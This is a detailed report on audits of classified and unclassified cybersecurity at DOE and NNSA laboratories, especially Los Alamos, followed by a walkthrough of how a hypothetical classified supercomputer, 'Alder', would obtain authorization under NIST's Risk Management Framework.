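Several groups had the chance to find and fix these weaknesses before the auditors arrived. NNSA headquarters assessed classified cybersecurity at two of the sites but never told them what it had found. One NNSA field office evaluated its laboratory's program in fiscal year 2007 but did not identify or track fixes for the lack of separation or the incomplete inventories. The authorizing official at another field office said a lack of resources had kept him from doing effective surveys for a year. The contractors' self-assessments at four sites also had faults. Some were late, and some used testers who were not independent enough of the people who had installed the controls.

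GAO had reached a similar conclusion about NNSA's security in January 2007, when it found that the agency could not yet show that it was meeting all its objectives at every site. A lack of money was probably not the whole explanation. NNSA officials told the DOE Office of Inspector General that the agency had spent just over $90 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2006, and another federal reviewer or two at each field office would have cost little by comparison.

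The department's independent inspectors had reported similar weaknesses, and headquarters and the sites had not always corrected them. The inspectors then worked in the Office of Health, Safety and Security, which did the yearly evaluation of classified systems that EA-60 does now. They could also run penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with permission. The Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Security Evaluations (Reports to the Office of Independent Oversight)* describes scans and controlled break-in attempts against the department's internet defenses. The OIG's auditors mostly read plans and policies and talked to officials. A penetration test can reveal that a server is vulnerable, but someone has to read the security plan to discover that no official ever approved the server.

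The yearly evaluations of classified systems rarely become public. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, has posted one from September 2006. The 31-page report is the sixth in a series that inspectors began under an earlier information security law and continued under FISMA. The inspectors evaluated the department's progress in setting up, carrying out and assessing its security program for national security systems.

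One month later, police found the thumb drive from Los Alamos. The department's independent inspectors had not completed an inspection of the classified systems there for about four years. The department could therefore deliver its yearly evaluation without a recent inspection of one of its most sensitive sites. FISMA allowed this because the yearly tests need to cover only a subset of systems. The evaluation helps in judging the department's program as a whole, but it is weak evidence that any particular laboratory is secure.

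### Unclassified systems and the 99.8 percent

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Certification and Accreditation of Unclassified Information Systems* (2007) had already reported many of the same faults in the department's unclassified systems. Auditors examined 14 sites, including Los Alamos and Sandia, between September 2005 and August 2006.

| What the auditors found | Sites out of 14 |
|---|---|
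| Did not adequately examine security controls | 9 |
| Had no inventory of the hardware and software inside the boundary | 6 |
| Did not identify the remaining risk that the official was accepting | 6 |
| Did not do the required yearly self-assessments | 6 |
| Did not assess the risks of individual systems | 5 |
| Had incomplete information on connections to other systems | 5 |
| Did not properly test contingency plans | 5 |
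| Had no required plan of action and milestones for known weaknesses | 4 |
| Let a contractor official accredit systems | 2 |

Accreditation is a decision to accept a system's remaining risk, but some sites did not identify that risk. The auditors concluded that officials at those sites could not have determined from the documents what risk they were accepting. NNSA blamed the accreditation of systems without complete documents on some senior officials' lack of understanding and training.

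The two sites where a contractor official accredited systems were NNSA national laboratories, probably Los Alamos and Sandia, the only NNSA laboratories on the auditors' list. At one of them, the contractor official had accredited the financial and personnel systems, which contained private personal information.

The audit also showed that a count of approvals can be misleading. For fiscal year 2003, the department told the White House budget office that it had accredited about 83 percent of its systems. The OIG found that only 26 percent had been properly certified and accredited. The department then gave its sites until June 30, 2004 to certify and accredit 90 percent. Officials said they could not do the work that quickly, and one acknowledged that it had become a "paperwork process". Two years later, many sites still relied on the incomplete approvals that resulted.

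For fiscal year 2006, the department reported that it had accredited 99.8 percent of its systems. The auditors believed that the share with a proper accreditation was significantly lower, but this time they did not give their own figure. An agency can raise its accreditation rate quickly by signing more approvals, whether or not anyone has tested the systems.

Bodman's order to Los Alamos, issued six months after this audit, could have led to the same problem. The laboratory had 17 months to comply, more time than sites had for the 2004 deadline, but a count of reaccredited systems could not show whether officials had looked closely at each one.

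NNSA disputed part of the 2007 audit. It argued that its sites had to follow its own policy letters rather than NIST's requirements directly, and it believed the letters generally satisfied those requirements. The auditors replied, more convincingly, that FISMA required agencies to follow NIST's requirements, and that the letters left some of them out, including the monitoring of controls after accreditation. No NNSA site had fully implemented even the letters, and the sites' estimates of when they might do so ranged from 2009 to 2015.

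In its fiscal year 2009 evaluation of unclassified computing, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that most sites had acted on weaknesses from the year before and had improved their certification work.

### Four recommendations, two of them disputed

The August 2008 audit of classified systems ended with four recommendations:

1. Update the department's policies to reflect current requirements for classified systems.
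2. Use the current program cyber security plans for all future certifications and accreditations.
3. Immediately put high-risk controls in place, such as separation of duties and two-factor authentication.
4. Improve NNSA's monitoring of certification and accreditation at headquarters and at its sites.

The department's management accepted the first and third recommendations but disagreed with the second and fourth as drafted, so the auditors revised both. On the second, they acknowledged that every program office had by then updated its plan to match the new manual. They still wanted a recommendation on using the plans, and the evidence supported one, because the sites outside NNSA had accredited systems that did not meet plans already in force.

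The auditors narrowed the fourth recommendation to cover only NNSA, which suggests that the draft had also criticized other parts of the department. NNSA agreed with all the recommendations addressed to it. The narrower recommendation left out at least one site with faulty contractor self-assessments, because the auditors had found such faults at four of the six sites and only three of the six belonged to NNSA.

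The third recommendation was the most urgent because it could apply to systems that already had approval, whereas the second applied only to future accreditations. Without the third, the 18 systems and nearly 300 workstations with new approvals could keep their old controls until those approvals expired.

On August 12, the day after the audit's date, the Department of Energy approved another manual, which set minimum cybersecurity process requirements for classified and unclassified information. The department must have written most of it before the auditors reported. Contracting officers had 90 days after receiving notice to add the manual's requirements to the laboratories' contracts.

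## What GAO found when it tested the Los Alamos networks, 2008 to 2009

The inspector general's audits had shown that approvals could rest on faulty plans, but not how easily someone could get past a computer's controls. GAO looked into that at Los Alamos after the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked it to review the laboratory's security following the 2006 theft, according to GAO's testimony to the committee, *Nuclear Security* (2008). It tested the unclassified network first and reported in September 2008. It then examined the classified network from November 2008 to July 2009, as Los Alamos was finishing the reaccreditation that Bodman had ordered, so it could check how well the newly approved systems were protected.

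### The unclassified network

The unclassified network was much larger than the classified one, with more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users. GAO focused on the protected part of this network, where the laboratory kept export-controlled data, sensitive but unclassified nuclear information and employees' Social Security numbers. Laboratory officials said their firewalls and other defenses had blocked more than 10 million probes a month in 2007.

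The testers examined routers, switches, firewalls and servers, and inspected the buildings that housed them. Users logged in with a strong combination of a token card, a personal identification number and a one-time code. Once logged in, however, a user could create a simple password that was enough by itself to open email and shared files. Staff also shared default passwords for some network devices and managed internal firewalls and switches over unencrypted connections, so anyone listening in could have learned how to log in to a firewall.

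Los Alamos often scanned the network for known flaws, but it left out databases and did not let the scanner log in to the machines, though logging in would have revealed more. GAO's testers found outdated database software and a missing critical patch for an operating system. They also found unsecured buildings full of network equipment, with signs visible from the street indicating what was inside.

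The Department of Energy already knew about many of these problems. Its independent inspectors had reported that the laboratory's tests mostly checked statements in the security plan and did little to try out the controls. They also noted that Los Alamos estimated the number of systems on the network at anywhere from 25,000 to 35,000. Such a wide range makes it hard for an official to judge the network's risk before accepting it. In their latest assessment, the inspectors found that the laboratory had made little or no progress in correcting its certification and accreditation.

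The sharpest disagreement was over foreign nationals' access to the unclassified network. In May 2008, 688 people from 64 other countries could use it, some of them remotely. Of the 688, 22 percent came from China, and 301 came from countries the department considered sensitive because of concerns about national security, nuclear proliferation or terrorism. The laboratory's former chief of security called it a "bad idea" to have foreign nationals on the network at all, and NNSA's deputy chief of information security wanted them to work in a tightly controlled environment, with few exceptions. Laboratory officials answered that these scientists could not do their jobs without the network, that some had skills hard to find in the United States, and that foreign postdoctoral researchers were an important source of technical staff.

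Both sides had a point, but a scientist can need a computer network without needing the one that holds export-controlled data. Los Alamos later moved foreign nationals to a separate network, the Open Collaborative Enclave.

GAO made 11 recommendations in public and another 41, on specific technical fixes, in a restricted report. NNSA agreed to all 52 in January 2009.

### Five weaknesses in the classified network

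For the second audit, GAO chose five systems on the classified network because the laboratory's nuclear weapons work depended on them. Its testers looked for vulnerabilities in each one and read the security plans, test results, training records and repair plans. Five systems chosen this way can't represent the whole network, which had more than 3,900 devices.

GAO found weaknesses in five areas. It kept the details and its 21 recommendations for the classified version of its report, so the public can judge only in general terms how an insider could have exploited each weakness.

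**Authentication** verifies that users are who they claim to be. NNSA required staff to change passwords at least every six months on systems where a leak or corruption of data would do medium or high harm, and it banned sharing passwords except in an emergency or where an approved security plan allowed it. The laboratory's own policy called for a token card and one-time code wherever practical. Los Alamos did not always manage its passwords securely, so a malicious insider might have guessed a colleague's password and used it to access the colleague's files, and the logs would have attributed the activity to the colleague.

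Access rights determine what a user can open after logging in. Under the principle of least privilege, users should have access only to the files and programs their work requires. Los Alamos gave them more than that, and it also left unneeded services running on its computers. An insider with excessive access can read material outside their job without defeating any control.

Los Alamos encrypted only some of the data on its network and servers and did not always follow NNSA's encryption rules. It also had no detailed guidance on whether systems should use encrypted connections. An insider who intercepts unencrypted traffic or obtains unencrypted files can read them.

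Monitoring should record who did what on a system, and when. Los Alamos logged some events, including successful and failed logins, but not others. Failed logins can reveal someone guessing passwords, but not a cleared employee who logs in normally and then browses files unrelated to their work.

Software configuration covers security settings and fixing known flaws. Los Alamos had not dealt effectively with certain vulnerabilities in its systems, some of which might have let an insider gain more control over a computer than the laboratory had granted them.

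The weaknesses are more serious in combination. An insider who uses a colleague's password also gains that colleague's excessive access, and incomplete logs make both harder to notice. GAO did not say publicly whether its testers had combined the flaws in this way, or whether anyone had ever exploited them.

### What the new approvals missed

Los Alamos reaccredited all its classified systems in 2008 to satisfy the Compliance Order. The work included a new procedure for managing risk, a risk assessment tool and training for the staff who would use it. The laboratory based its certification tests on NIST's guidance, as NNSA's field office had instructed in January 2008. GAO then ran its own tests on five systems and found many vulnerabilities that the laboratory's tests had missed.

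The first gaps were in the risk assessments. In one of the five security plans, the assessment did not follow the laboratory's latest method and contained no evidence of a comprehensive threat analysis. The other four plans stated that the laboratory had not evaluated all known threats and vulnerabilities. An authorizing official who read those four plans could therefore have seen, before accepting the risk, that it had not been fully assessed.

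All five plans also left out certain technical controls in areas where GAO found weaknesses. The certification tests could therefore easily miss these weaknesses, just as they could miss the servers and scanners that the inspector general's auditors had found missing from other plans. A comprehensive vulnerability scan might have caught some of the flaws anyway, because it examines the machines directly, but Los Alamos had not run one on the whole classified network.

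The laboratory's tests still found 104 weaknesses in the five systems, an average of about 21 each, but Los Alamos had not developed plans to correct them. Without a deadline for each repair, a risk accepted for a few months can remain indefinitely.

The number 104 is hard to interpret. Some of the weaknesses may have been minor documentation problems, since the tests on four systems had identified missing or outdated laboratory guidance. Los Alamos may also have had little time to write the repair plans, because reaccreditation was due in December 2008 and GAO finished its work the following July. A field office official said the laboratory was working on the plans.

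The field office was probably still right that the contractor had completed the Compliance Order, because Bodman had told the laboratory to get its classified systems reaccredited, and it did. GAO instead tested whether the controls worked.

The laboratory's organization made consistent security harder. Each operating division secured its own computers on the classified network, and the central cybersecurity group had no authority to make the divisions follow laboratory policy. As a result, Los Alamos did not always apply security fixes uniformly across the network. The department's independent inspectors had reported in 2008 that many organizations that ran their own security did it less well than those under central management.

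All 176 people with special privileges on the five systems had taken the yearly training course meant for every classified user, but the laboratory did not require its system administrators to take more specialized training. Only one of the five systems had a recently tested contingency plan that covered everything laboratory policy required.

NNSA was partly to blame because it did not issue instructions for carrying out the department's 2007 manual until May 2008, which left Los Alamos only seven months to finish reaccrediting its classified systems.

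### Moving the risk from disks to the network

In response to losing disks, Los Alamos had gotten rid of most of those it had left. According to GAO, it moved much of the information on them to the classified network, removed functions that let users create or copy disks, and introduced computers that could not create them. These were the engineered controls Bodman had asked for, and they made it harder to repeat the 2006 theft.

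Laboratory officials acknowledged that they were trading a physical risk for a cybersecurity risk. A senior official told GAO that the laboratory minimized the new risk by protecting the network appropriately and controlling access to it. The following year, GAO tested five of the network's most important systems and found that Los Alamos was doing neither adequately.

Los Alamos kept track of each accountable disk, but it did not mark the classification level of individual documents on the network or keep an inventory of their number and types. GAO concluded that the laboratory therefore could not tell whether unauthorized people were opening classified information or authorized people were misusing it.

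Giving everything on the network the same high level of protection would keep unlabeled files from getting too little, but it wouldn't determine which users should see a particular file. An inventory wouldn't necessarily reveal a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, but it would help investigators work out what a suspect could have taken and how much damage it might do.

GAO credited the laboratory with isolating the classified network from outside access but concluded that the weaknesses "could be exploited by a knowledgeable insider". The network had about 3,800 users.

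An insider would still have had to get the data out of the building. Los Alamos had made that harder by removing disk functions and searching more people as they left vault-type rooms, so the risk of someone carrying out data on another thumb drive had probably fallen. But one person could now reach more information from a single desk.

### $433 million and an argument over security funding

Los Alamos spent about $433 million on its classified network from fiscal year 2001 to 2008, in constant 2009 dollars. Yearly spending rose from about $20 million to $80 million. GAO divided the total into four parts:

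| Purpose | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $322 million | 74% |
| Extending the network across the laboratory | $48 million | 11% |
| Core classified cybersecurity program | $45 million | 10% |
| Special initiatives, such as software that checks documents for hidden classified data before release | $19 million | 4% |

The Roadrunner supercomputer cost about $98 million to buy, more than twice what the laboratory spent on the core security program over eight years.

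The 10 percent share doesn't prove that Los Alamos neglected security, because supercomputers are expensive and a more expensive one doesn't necessarily cost more to protect. The share is also too low because it leaves out self-assessments, policy work and repair plans, for which the laboratory could not separate classified from unclassified spending. For the earlier audit, Los Alamos had told GAO that it spent $87.7 million on protecting and maintaining the classified network from 2001 to 2007. That is almost twice the spending counted in the 10 percent share, over a shorter period, but the two figures probably cover different activities. Los Alamos spent another $51.4 million on protecting the unclassified network over the same seven years.

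The laboratory thought its cybersecurity program was underfunded. For fiscal year 2007 it asked NNSA for more than $17 million to run the program on both networks and received $15 million. For 2008 it asked for $27 million and received $18 million. By its own analysis, the shortfall limited its ability to investigate incidents, keep an inventory of its computers, install patches and introduce two-factor authentication.

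NNSA's chief information officer told GAO that the agency had based its funding decisions on available money and evaluations of risk, and that the laboratory had asked for more than NNSA had. During the first audit, NNSA officials had said that Los Alamos prepared its requests ad hoc, without justifying them or basing them on a well-defined assessment of threats. They also called the claims in the three laboratory directors' 2006 letter unsubstantiated.

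Neither Los Alamos nor NNSA could prove its case about funding. NNSA could not produce any written guidance on how a laboratory should rank its cybersecurity needs, and the department's independent inspectors had found in 2007 that the agency had no formal way of distributing the money according to risk. The same inspectors concluded that NNSA had underfunded cybersecurity at Los Alamos, and the work the laboratory said it couldn't afford overlapped with the weaknesses GAO found in passwords and software. Both points support the laboratory's case, but a lack of money is a weak justification for approving a system on the basis of an incomplete risk assessment.

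The $9 million that NNSA withheld in 2008 was roughly a sixth of what Los Alamos spent to buy Roadrunner that year, a small sum beside the cost of the machines it would have helped protect. The comparison is not quite fair, because NNSA paid for simulation and cybersecurity through separate offices, and the laboratory could not simply move money between them.

### Two people to oversee the laboratory's cybersecurity

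In February 2009, NNSA's field office at Los Alamos had the equivalent of two full-time staff overseeing cybersecurity, only slightly more than the 1.5 who reviewed systems there before the 2006 theft. NNSA officials told GAO the office needed four to make sure the laboratory kept up the improvements made under the Compliance Order. The field office's manager said it did not need more staff.

Nobody had done a comprehensive review that could settle the question, but the NNSA officials had the better argument. The field office had to survey the laboratory's cybersecurity every year by reviewing documents, testing performance and observing work, and the two networks together had about 29,000 devices. The office also had too few staff for physical security. In October 2007 it had 13 security staff, which its officials said was enough to cover only 15 percent of the laboratory's facilities.

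NNSA relied on yearly surveys to check cybersecurity, and a case at Livermore suggests how much a weak survey of this kind can miss. In 2007 NNSA gave that laboratory's physical security the highest possible rating. Six months later, the department's independent inspectors staged a mock terrorist attack there and gave the laboratory the lowest possible rating in two areas, according to GAO. The survey covered guards and the protection of classified objects, not computers, and GAO did not blame the difference on staffing.

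### Whether the improvements would last

Los Alamos had a history of improving its security after a scandal and then letting it slip. NNSA's security office said in 2007 that the laboratory had responded to each incident by changing policies and buying equipment, without dealing with the root causes. In June 2008, before publishing either network audit, GAO examined the three arrangements the laboratory was counting on to break this pattern. That review covered physical security, but the same arrangements were supposed to sustain improvements in computer security.

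The Compliance Order's threat of fines would end with the order's last actions in December 2008. The contractor was also building a Contractor Assurance System to measure its own performance and spot problems early. A field office official thought the system could take another three to four years to finish, and the laboratory's own assessment had found that parts of Los Alamos were not using it.

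The third was the yearly fee, which looked the most promising because it would continue for as long as the contract did. For fiscal year 2008 the contractor could earn up to $51.3 million for its performance. About $1.4 million of that depended on specific measures of physical security, nearly all of it for following existing rules and only $30,000 for a plan to improve security. NNSA set aside a further $1.2 million for cybersecurity, up from about $270,000 the year before.

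Such measures worked badly in fiscal year 2007. The contractor earned $2.4 million of the $2.7 million available for meeting specific security targets, even though police had found the stolen documents in the first weeks of that year. NNSA also offered a separate fee of more than $10 million for leadership and overall performance, and it awarded only 35 percent of that. The contractor lost over $6.5 million as a result, far more than all the specific security measures were worth. The fee could therefore penalize the contractor after a serious security failure, but it did much less to reward the contractor for preventing one.

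NNSA generally agreed with GAO's audit of the classified network but wanted GAO to acknowledge that the laboratory had since improved. GAO declined because it had not tested the reported fixes. NNSA also argued that it was too early to judge whether the improvements would last. It asked GAO to recommend that NNSA check whether they had 12 months after the order was completed, and GAO agreed.

### How the recommendations were closed

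GAO has marked all 14 public recommendations from the classified audit as implemented. It verified five in fiscal year 2012 and six in fiscal year 2014, and gave no date for the other three. The six from 2014 include some of the most important, which were to mark files, keep an inventory of them, complete the security plans and run comprehensive scans. Los Alamos may have finished that work earlier, but outside confirmation took at least four years, longer than the three-year term of an accreditation. GAO's public list does not cover the 21 classified recommendations, which addressed the specific flaws testers found.

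GAO reported in 2012 that NNSA had reviewed the field office's staffing and concluded that it needed more people, contrary to what the manager had said. NNSA then paid for three support staff. Because they were contractors, they could help with reviews but not approve systems.

The evidence for the unclassified network is weaker. GAO closed all 11 public recommendations, but its explanations for closing five of them cite only the NNSA administrator's written response. In one of those cases, the administrator said the laboratory was still carrying out the new procedures. GAO closed another three, on risk assessment, the security plan and testing, after the field office and NNSA confirmed that Los Alamos had completed the accreditations required by the Compliance Order. But GAO had found faults in the same three areas on the classified network after that network was reaccredited under the same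 order.

GAO also closed its recommendations on long-term security. Los Alamos issued a strategic security plan in September 2008, and GAO judged that NNSA's fee plans for 2010 and 2011 offered meaningful rewards for better security.

In February 2013, between GAO's two rounds of checks on the classified network, Friedman's office, the DOE Office of Inspector General, published *Management of Los Alamos National Laboratory's Cyber Security Program* (2013). Friedman credited the laboratory with acting on earlier findings but reported continuing concerns about how it managed risk, tested its systems and dealt with vulnerabilities. A spokeswoman for his office confirmed that some of the vulnerabilities affected systems that processed classified data, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Lab Remains Vulnerable to Cyberstrikes, Energy IG says* (2013). She would not say whether those systems were related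 to nuclear weapons.

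## How a classified supercomputer gets its authority to operate under rules since 2011

Before GAO had confirmed any of the repairs to the classified network at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy cancelled the manual under which officials had approved that network. The manual listed minimum controls for officials to check, but since May 2011 the department has asked them to assess the risk of each system. A new supercomputer now goes through the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework.

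### Why the department dropped its manuals

In Order 205.1B, the Department of Energy (2011) cancelled the 2007 manual for classified systems and four others, which covered the approval process, the erasing of disks, controls for unclassified systems and the handling of incidents. In their place, the order described four activities. A site's federal and contractor managers agree on how much risk they will tolerate. The authorizing official and the laboratory's chief information officer identify threats and weaknesses, then choose protections. Federal and contractor managers then keep checking whether the protections work.

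Officials wanted to move away from what they called a "controls compliance" approach, and they had a reasonable case. The 2007 manual set minimum controls according to the most sensitive information on a system, so one workstation in a vault could have the same minimum controls as a supercomputer with hundreds of users. The manual's detailed requirements had not produced compliance either. In 2008, the inspector general's auditors found that sites were still approving systems under requirements that the manual had replaced.

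Cost was also a factor. Defense Daily reported that NNSA expected to save tens of millions of dollars from similar changes to its security rules, including more flexible site protection plans and fewer controls on some classified disks.

The rest of the government was also moving toward one framework. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) adopted NIST's guides to assessing risk, choosing controls and testing them. The committee hoped that a shared framework would encourage reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's security work instead of repeating it (CNSS 2017). That would help the weapons laboratories, which exchange classified data with the Defense Department.

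Under the 2007 manual, a reviewer could show that a site had broken a specific rule, such as the ban on security officers acting as system administrators. Order 205.1B instead let the authorizing official decide which controls a classified system needed, based on how much risk the official would accept. Two laboratories could therefore protect the same kind of data differently and both comply. An auditor who objected would often have to dispute an official's judgment, and the audits of 2007 and 2008 had shown how poorly informed that judgment could be.

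The department also placed more trust in its contractors. Federal overseers were to focus on overall results and the output of each contractor's own assurance system, and to adjust their scrutiny to the contractor's record. The assurance system at Los Alamos was still unfinished in 2008. The contractors, who knew best which rules were impractical but also had the most to gain from looser ones, chose four of their chief information officers to advise on new cybersecurity policy.

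A federal official no longer had to authorize each unclassified system and could rely on the contractor's assurance system, but the official's role for classified systems still had to follow CNSS policy.

### Which versions are in force

NNSA adapted the department's approach for its own sites in *NAP-14.1D, Baseline Cyber Security Program* (2012). In July 2017 NNSA replaced that policy with Supplemental Directive 205.1, which also cancelled a separate 2008 policy on sending Restricted Data over the Pentagon's Secret-level network. The department then replaced its own order twice, but NNSA did not change its directive, which supplemented a withdrawn order for more than five years.

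| Date | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | DOE Order 205.1B | Replaced in 2019 |
| December 2012 | NNSA policy NAP-14.1D | Replaced in 2017 |
| July 2017 | NNSA Supplemental Directive 205.1 | Replaced in 2024 |
| May 2019 | DOE Order 205.1C | Replaced in 2024 |
| April 2024 | DOE Order 205.1D | In force |
| September 2024 | NNSA Supplemental Directive 205.1A | In force, with a minor change from April 2025 |

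NNSA issued the revision it had promised GAO almost 17 months later than planned. In 2022, it planned to finish by April 30, 2023, after the Institute for Defense Analyses had reviewed its compliance with federal requirements, according to Exchange Monitor. The new directive came out on September 24, 2024, and GAO accepted it and closed its recommendation.

The laboratories' contracts are the best guide to which rules bind them. Order 205.1D entered the Los Alamos contract in October 2024, five months after the department approved it (Department of Energy, 2025). Another contract change replaced NNSA's 2017 directive with the new one (Department of Energy, 2025). The new directive's April 2025 revision was only administrative, according to the Nevada site's contract (Department of Energy, 2025). The revised version was on the Los Alamos list updated in January 2026 (Department of Energy,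 2026). Fermilab, a physics laboratory outside NNSA, still listed Order 205.1D in its contract in August 2026. NNSA's web page still marked the 2017 directive as current in September 2025, so it could have misled anyone who relied on it.

Order 205.1D still describes security in terms of risk, but it restored many firm requirements. The Department of Energy now requires a contingency plan for every system, which the site must test each year. It also requires a phishing-resistant login method, such as a smart card, and software on every computer to detect signs of an attack. Authorizing officials must complete training within 60 days of their appointment and every year afterwards. The 2011 order relied heavily on their judgment but set no such deadline. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum made NIST's standards the minimum for all national security systems unless CNSS decides otherwise,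 according to the National Law Review.

### Preparing for a machine called Alder

Suppose that a weapons laboratory wants a new cluster, Alder, with 3,000 compute nodes (the individual computers that do the calculations) and 700 users. It will simulate warheads using Secret Restricted Data in several Sigma categories, but not Sigma 14. Alder is invented, and so are the faults and dates below, but the steps are those of the framework:

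1. Prepare: name the people responsible and settle how much risk is tolerable.
2. Categorize: judge how much harm a failure of the system could do.
3. Select: choose the security controls.
4. Implement: put them in place and describe them in the system security plan.
5. Assess: test whether they work.
6. Authorize: decide whether the system may run.
7. Monitor: keep checking the controls and watch for changes.

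Preparation starts well before Alder arrives. The laboratory names an information system security officer and a system owner, who is the manager responsible for the machine's budget or for the work it will do. NNSA ensures that a federal authorizing official is in place. The laboratory and NNSA also have to establish whether Alder is a national security system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* opens with that question and a checklist for answering it. At DOE, every classified system is a national security system.

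Next, under Order 205.1D, buyers have to write security specifications into the purchase contracts for parts of a national security system and obtain warranties that cover them. They must also assess a supplier's supply chain before buying. NNSA's 2024 directive requires contractors to pass its basic cybersecurity requirements on to subcontractors, which for Alder would include an outside company that installs the storage. The laboratory has the most leverage at this stage. If a vendor's management software can't send its logs to the laboratory's monitoring system, it is much easier to insist on a fix before paying for the machine.

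### Drawing the boundary

The authorizing official approves whatever is inside the authorization boundary. For a supercomputer, that boundary has to include equipment that most users will never notice.

| Part of Alder | What it does | What an insider could do with control of it |
|---|---|---|
| Login nodes | Let users sign in, edit programs and submit jobs | Steal the sessions of everyone who signs in |
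| Scheduler | Decides when and where each job runs, and under whose name | Run a job as another user and read that user's files |
| Compute nodes | Run the simulations | Read data that an earlier job left in memory |
| Storage | Holds the codes, input data and results | Copy or alter weapons data without running a job |
| Management network | Lets administrators start, reset and reinstall every node | Take over the whole machine |

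The management network is the most dangerous part of the system and the easiest to leave out of the security plan. Its controllers work even when a node's operating system is off, so security software on the node can't monitor them. The people writing the plan might leave the network out because they regard it as supporting infrastructure, much as staff at Los Alamos left out scanners that seemed too cheap to list.

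The laboratory leaves users' workstations, the site's classified network, the long-term archive and the service that checks identities outside the boundary, although Alder depends on them. Each needs its own approval, and Order 205.1D requires written agreements for connections between systems. The agreement should state who responds if an attack spreads from one system to the other.

Shared storage is harder to assign to a boundary. If an older cluster also uses Alder's file system, its administrators may be able to read Alder's data through their own machine, even if the laboratory puts the storage inside Alder's boundary. A sensible solution is to give the storage its own security plan and approval, and to require both clusters to follow its connection rules. The official who approves Alder then has to read the storage plan as well.

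Before testing starts, the security officer should compare the plan's inventory with what is in the room. Friedman recommended physical inspections after the 2006 theft. For Alder, an inspection would mean walking along the racks with the list and then scanning the network for anything not on it.

### Setting the three categories

The CNSS instruction *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) covers the framework's second and third steps. The laboratory rates a system separately for loss of confidentiality (someone sees data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data or programs) and availability (the system can't be used when needed). Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

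For confidentiality, Order 205.1B translated the classification of the data into a rating:

| Most sensitive information on the system | Rating for confidentiality |
|---|---|
| Confidential, not Restricted Data | Low |
| Confidential Restricted Data | Moderate |
| Secret, not Restricted Data | Moderate |
| Secret Restricted Data, including most Sigma categories | Moderate to high |
| Secret Restricted Data in Sigma 14 | High |
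| Top Secret, whether or not it is Restricted Data | High |

An earlier table started Secret Restricted Data at high, and officials could then use a risk assessment to justify fewer controls. Order 205.1D has no such table and instead requires a process for setting the ratings according to the CNSS instruction. A cautious official would still start Alder at high and keep it there, because the machine will hold complete warhead simulations and serve 700 people who don't all need to see the same simulations.

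Under the 2011 order, the other two ratings, for integrity and availability, depended on how the owners of the information and the system used the data, not on its classification. Suppose Alder's owner proposes a moderate integrity rating because scientists compare their simulations with old test data and would probably notice a strange result. The security officer objects that someone could alter a code so slightly that its results remained plausible, and that the laboratory can't set off a warhead to check them. The official agrees with the security officer and sets the rating at high.

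Availability is easier to rate. If Alder broke down for two weeks, some work would move to an older machine and the rest would wait, so the owner rates availability low. Alder still needs a contingency plan.

### From categories to controls

NIST's catalog of controls, Special Publication 800-53, has more than a thousand entries, counting the optional additions to each control. They include locking an account after failed logins, screening staff and testing backups. The CNSS instruction lists these controls with the ratings at which each applies. The laboratory forms Alder's baseline from every control marked for high confidentiality, high integrity or low availability, counting each control only once.

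Each of the three kinds of failure gets one of three ratings, so 27 combinations are possible. For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings decides the whole baseline. Under that rule, Alder would need an alternate site ready to take over its computing merely because its data is secret. Keeping the ratings separate spares the laboratory from buying a second supercomputer for that reason.

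The laboratory then adjusts the baseline. NNSA's laboratories follow much the same sequence that the Pentagon's Defense Security Service (DSS) used for companies that hold classified contracts, though the rules differ. The DSS flow chart, in *DSS Risk Management Framework (RMF) Process* (Carbone, 2017), begins with the baseline and adds overlays, which are extra sets of controls for particular kinds of systems or information. The company may then tailor the controls, but it must justify the changes in its security plan.

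Tailoring matters on a supercomputer because software that constantly inspects each compute node for signs of an attack would take processor time from the simulations and could slow thousands of nodes that have to work in step. Alder's staff therefore propose running this software only on the login and management nodes. Each compute node would load a fresh, verified copy of its operating system whenever it restarts and would accept no direct logins. Order 205.1D requires the software on every computer, so the plan needs a waiver from the authorizing official. A good waiver would explain why the substitute protects the compute nodes about as well and which attacks it might miss.

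The official can't waive every requirement. On national security systems, Order 205.1D requires multifactor login and encryption of data in storage and in transit. If the laboratory can't encrypt the traffic between Alder's compute nodes without severely degrading the machine's performance, only the head of the agency can authorize an exception. A new system that uses unapproved encryption can't get an authority to operate at all. These rules limit what an official can approve under pressure to get an expensive machine running, but they could delay useful work over a small risk, since an outsider would already have to be inside the vault to intercept that traffic.

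### Controls that Alder inherits

The laboratory doesn't have to hire separate guards for Alder. Under the framework, a system can inherit controls that someone else provides and tests for the whole site. GAO counts naming these shared controls among six basic practices for managing cybersecurity risk. At Los Alamos, several of them rest on department orders in the operating contract:

| Inherited protection | Department order |
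|---|---|
| Clearances and background checks | 472.2A, Personnel Security |
| Fences, locks and alarms | 473.1A, Physical Protection Program |
| Armed guards | 473.2A, Protective Force Operations |
| Detection of insiders who may be a threat | 470.5A, Insider Threat Program |
| Protection against hidden listening devices and leaking signals | 470.6, Technical Security Program |
| Rules for marking and storing classified information | 471.6, Information Security |

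The laboratory's computing staff may provide some of the supercomputer's security controls, such as checking users' identities, monitoring logs and responding to incidents.

Inheriting controls avoids a lot of duplicated work, but a fault in a shared control affects every system that relies on it. If the central identity service keeps accounts open after people leave, Alder has that problem too, and its own testers may not look for it. Order 205.1D therefore makes the authorizing official responsible for ensuring that inherited controls are appropriate and effective. Alder's plan should list each inherited control's provider and the date it was last tested.

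Guards and clearances also offer limited protection against people who are allowed in, as the theft from the scanning room at Los Alamos showed. Alder therefore needs controls on the machine itself that limit what each user can open.

### Installing and testing the controls

During implementation, the contractor's staff configure Alder and update the security plan to match. For its first three months, Alder runs unclassified test problems on an open network so that the vendor's engineers can fix hardware faults even if they lack clearances. Staff then disconnect it, reinstall its software from trusted copies and move it to the classified network. They shouldn't reconnect it to the open network afterwards.

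Electronic equipment gives off signals from which a nearby listener can sometimes reconstruct data, a problem the government calls TEMPEST. Under Order 205.1B, a certified specialist had to evaluate a classified system for such signals at its first authorization and again after significant security changes, such as new components. Under Order 205.1D, a designated official must accept any remaining TEMPEST risk in writing, which can mean a second signature separate from the authority to operate.

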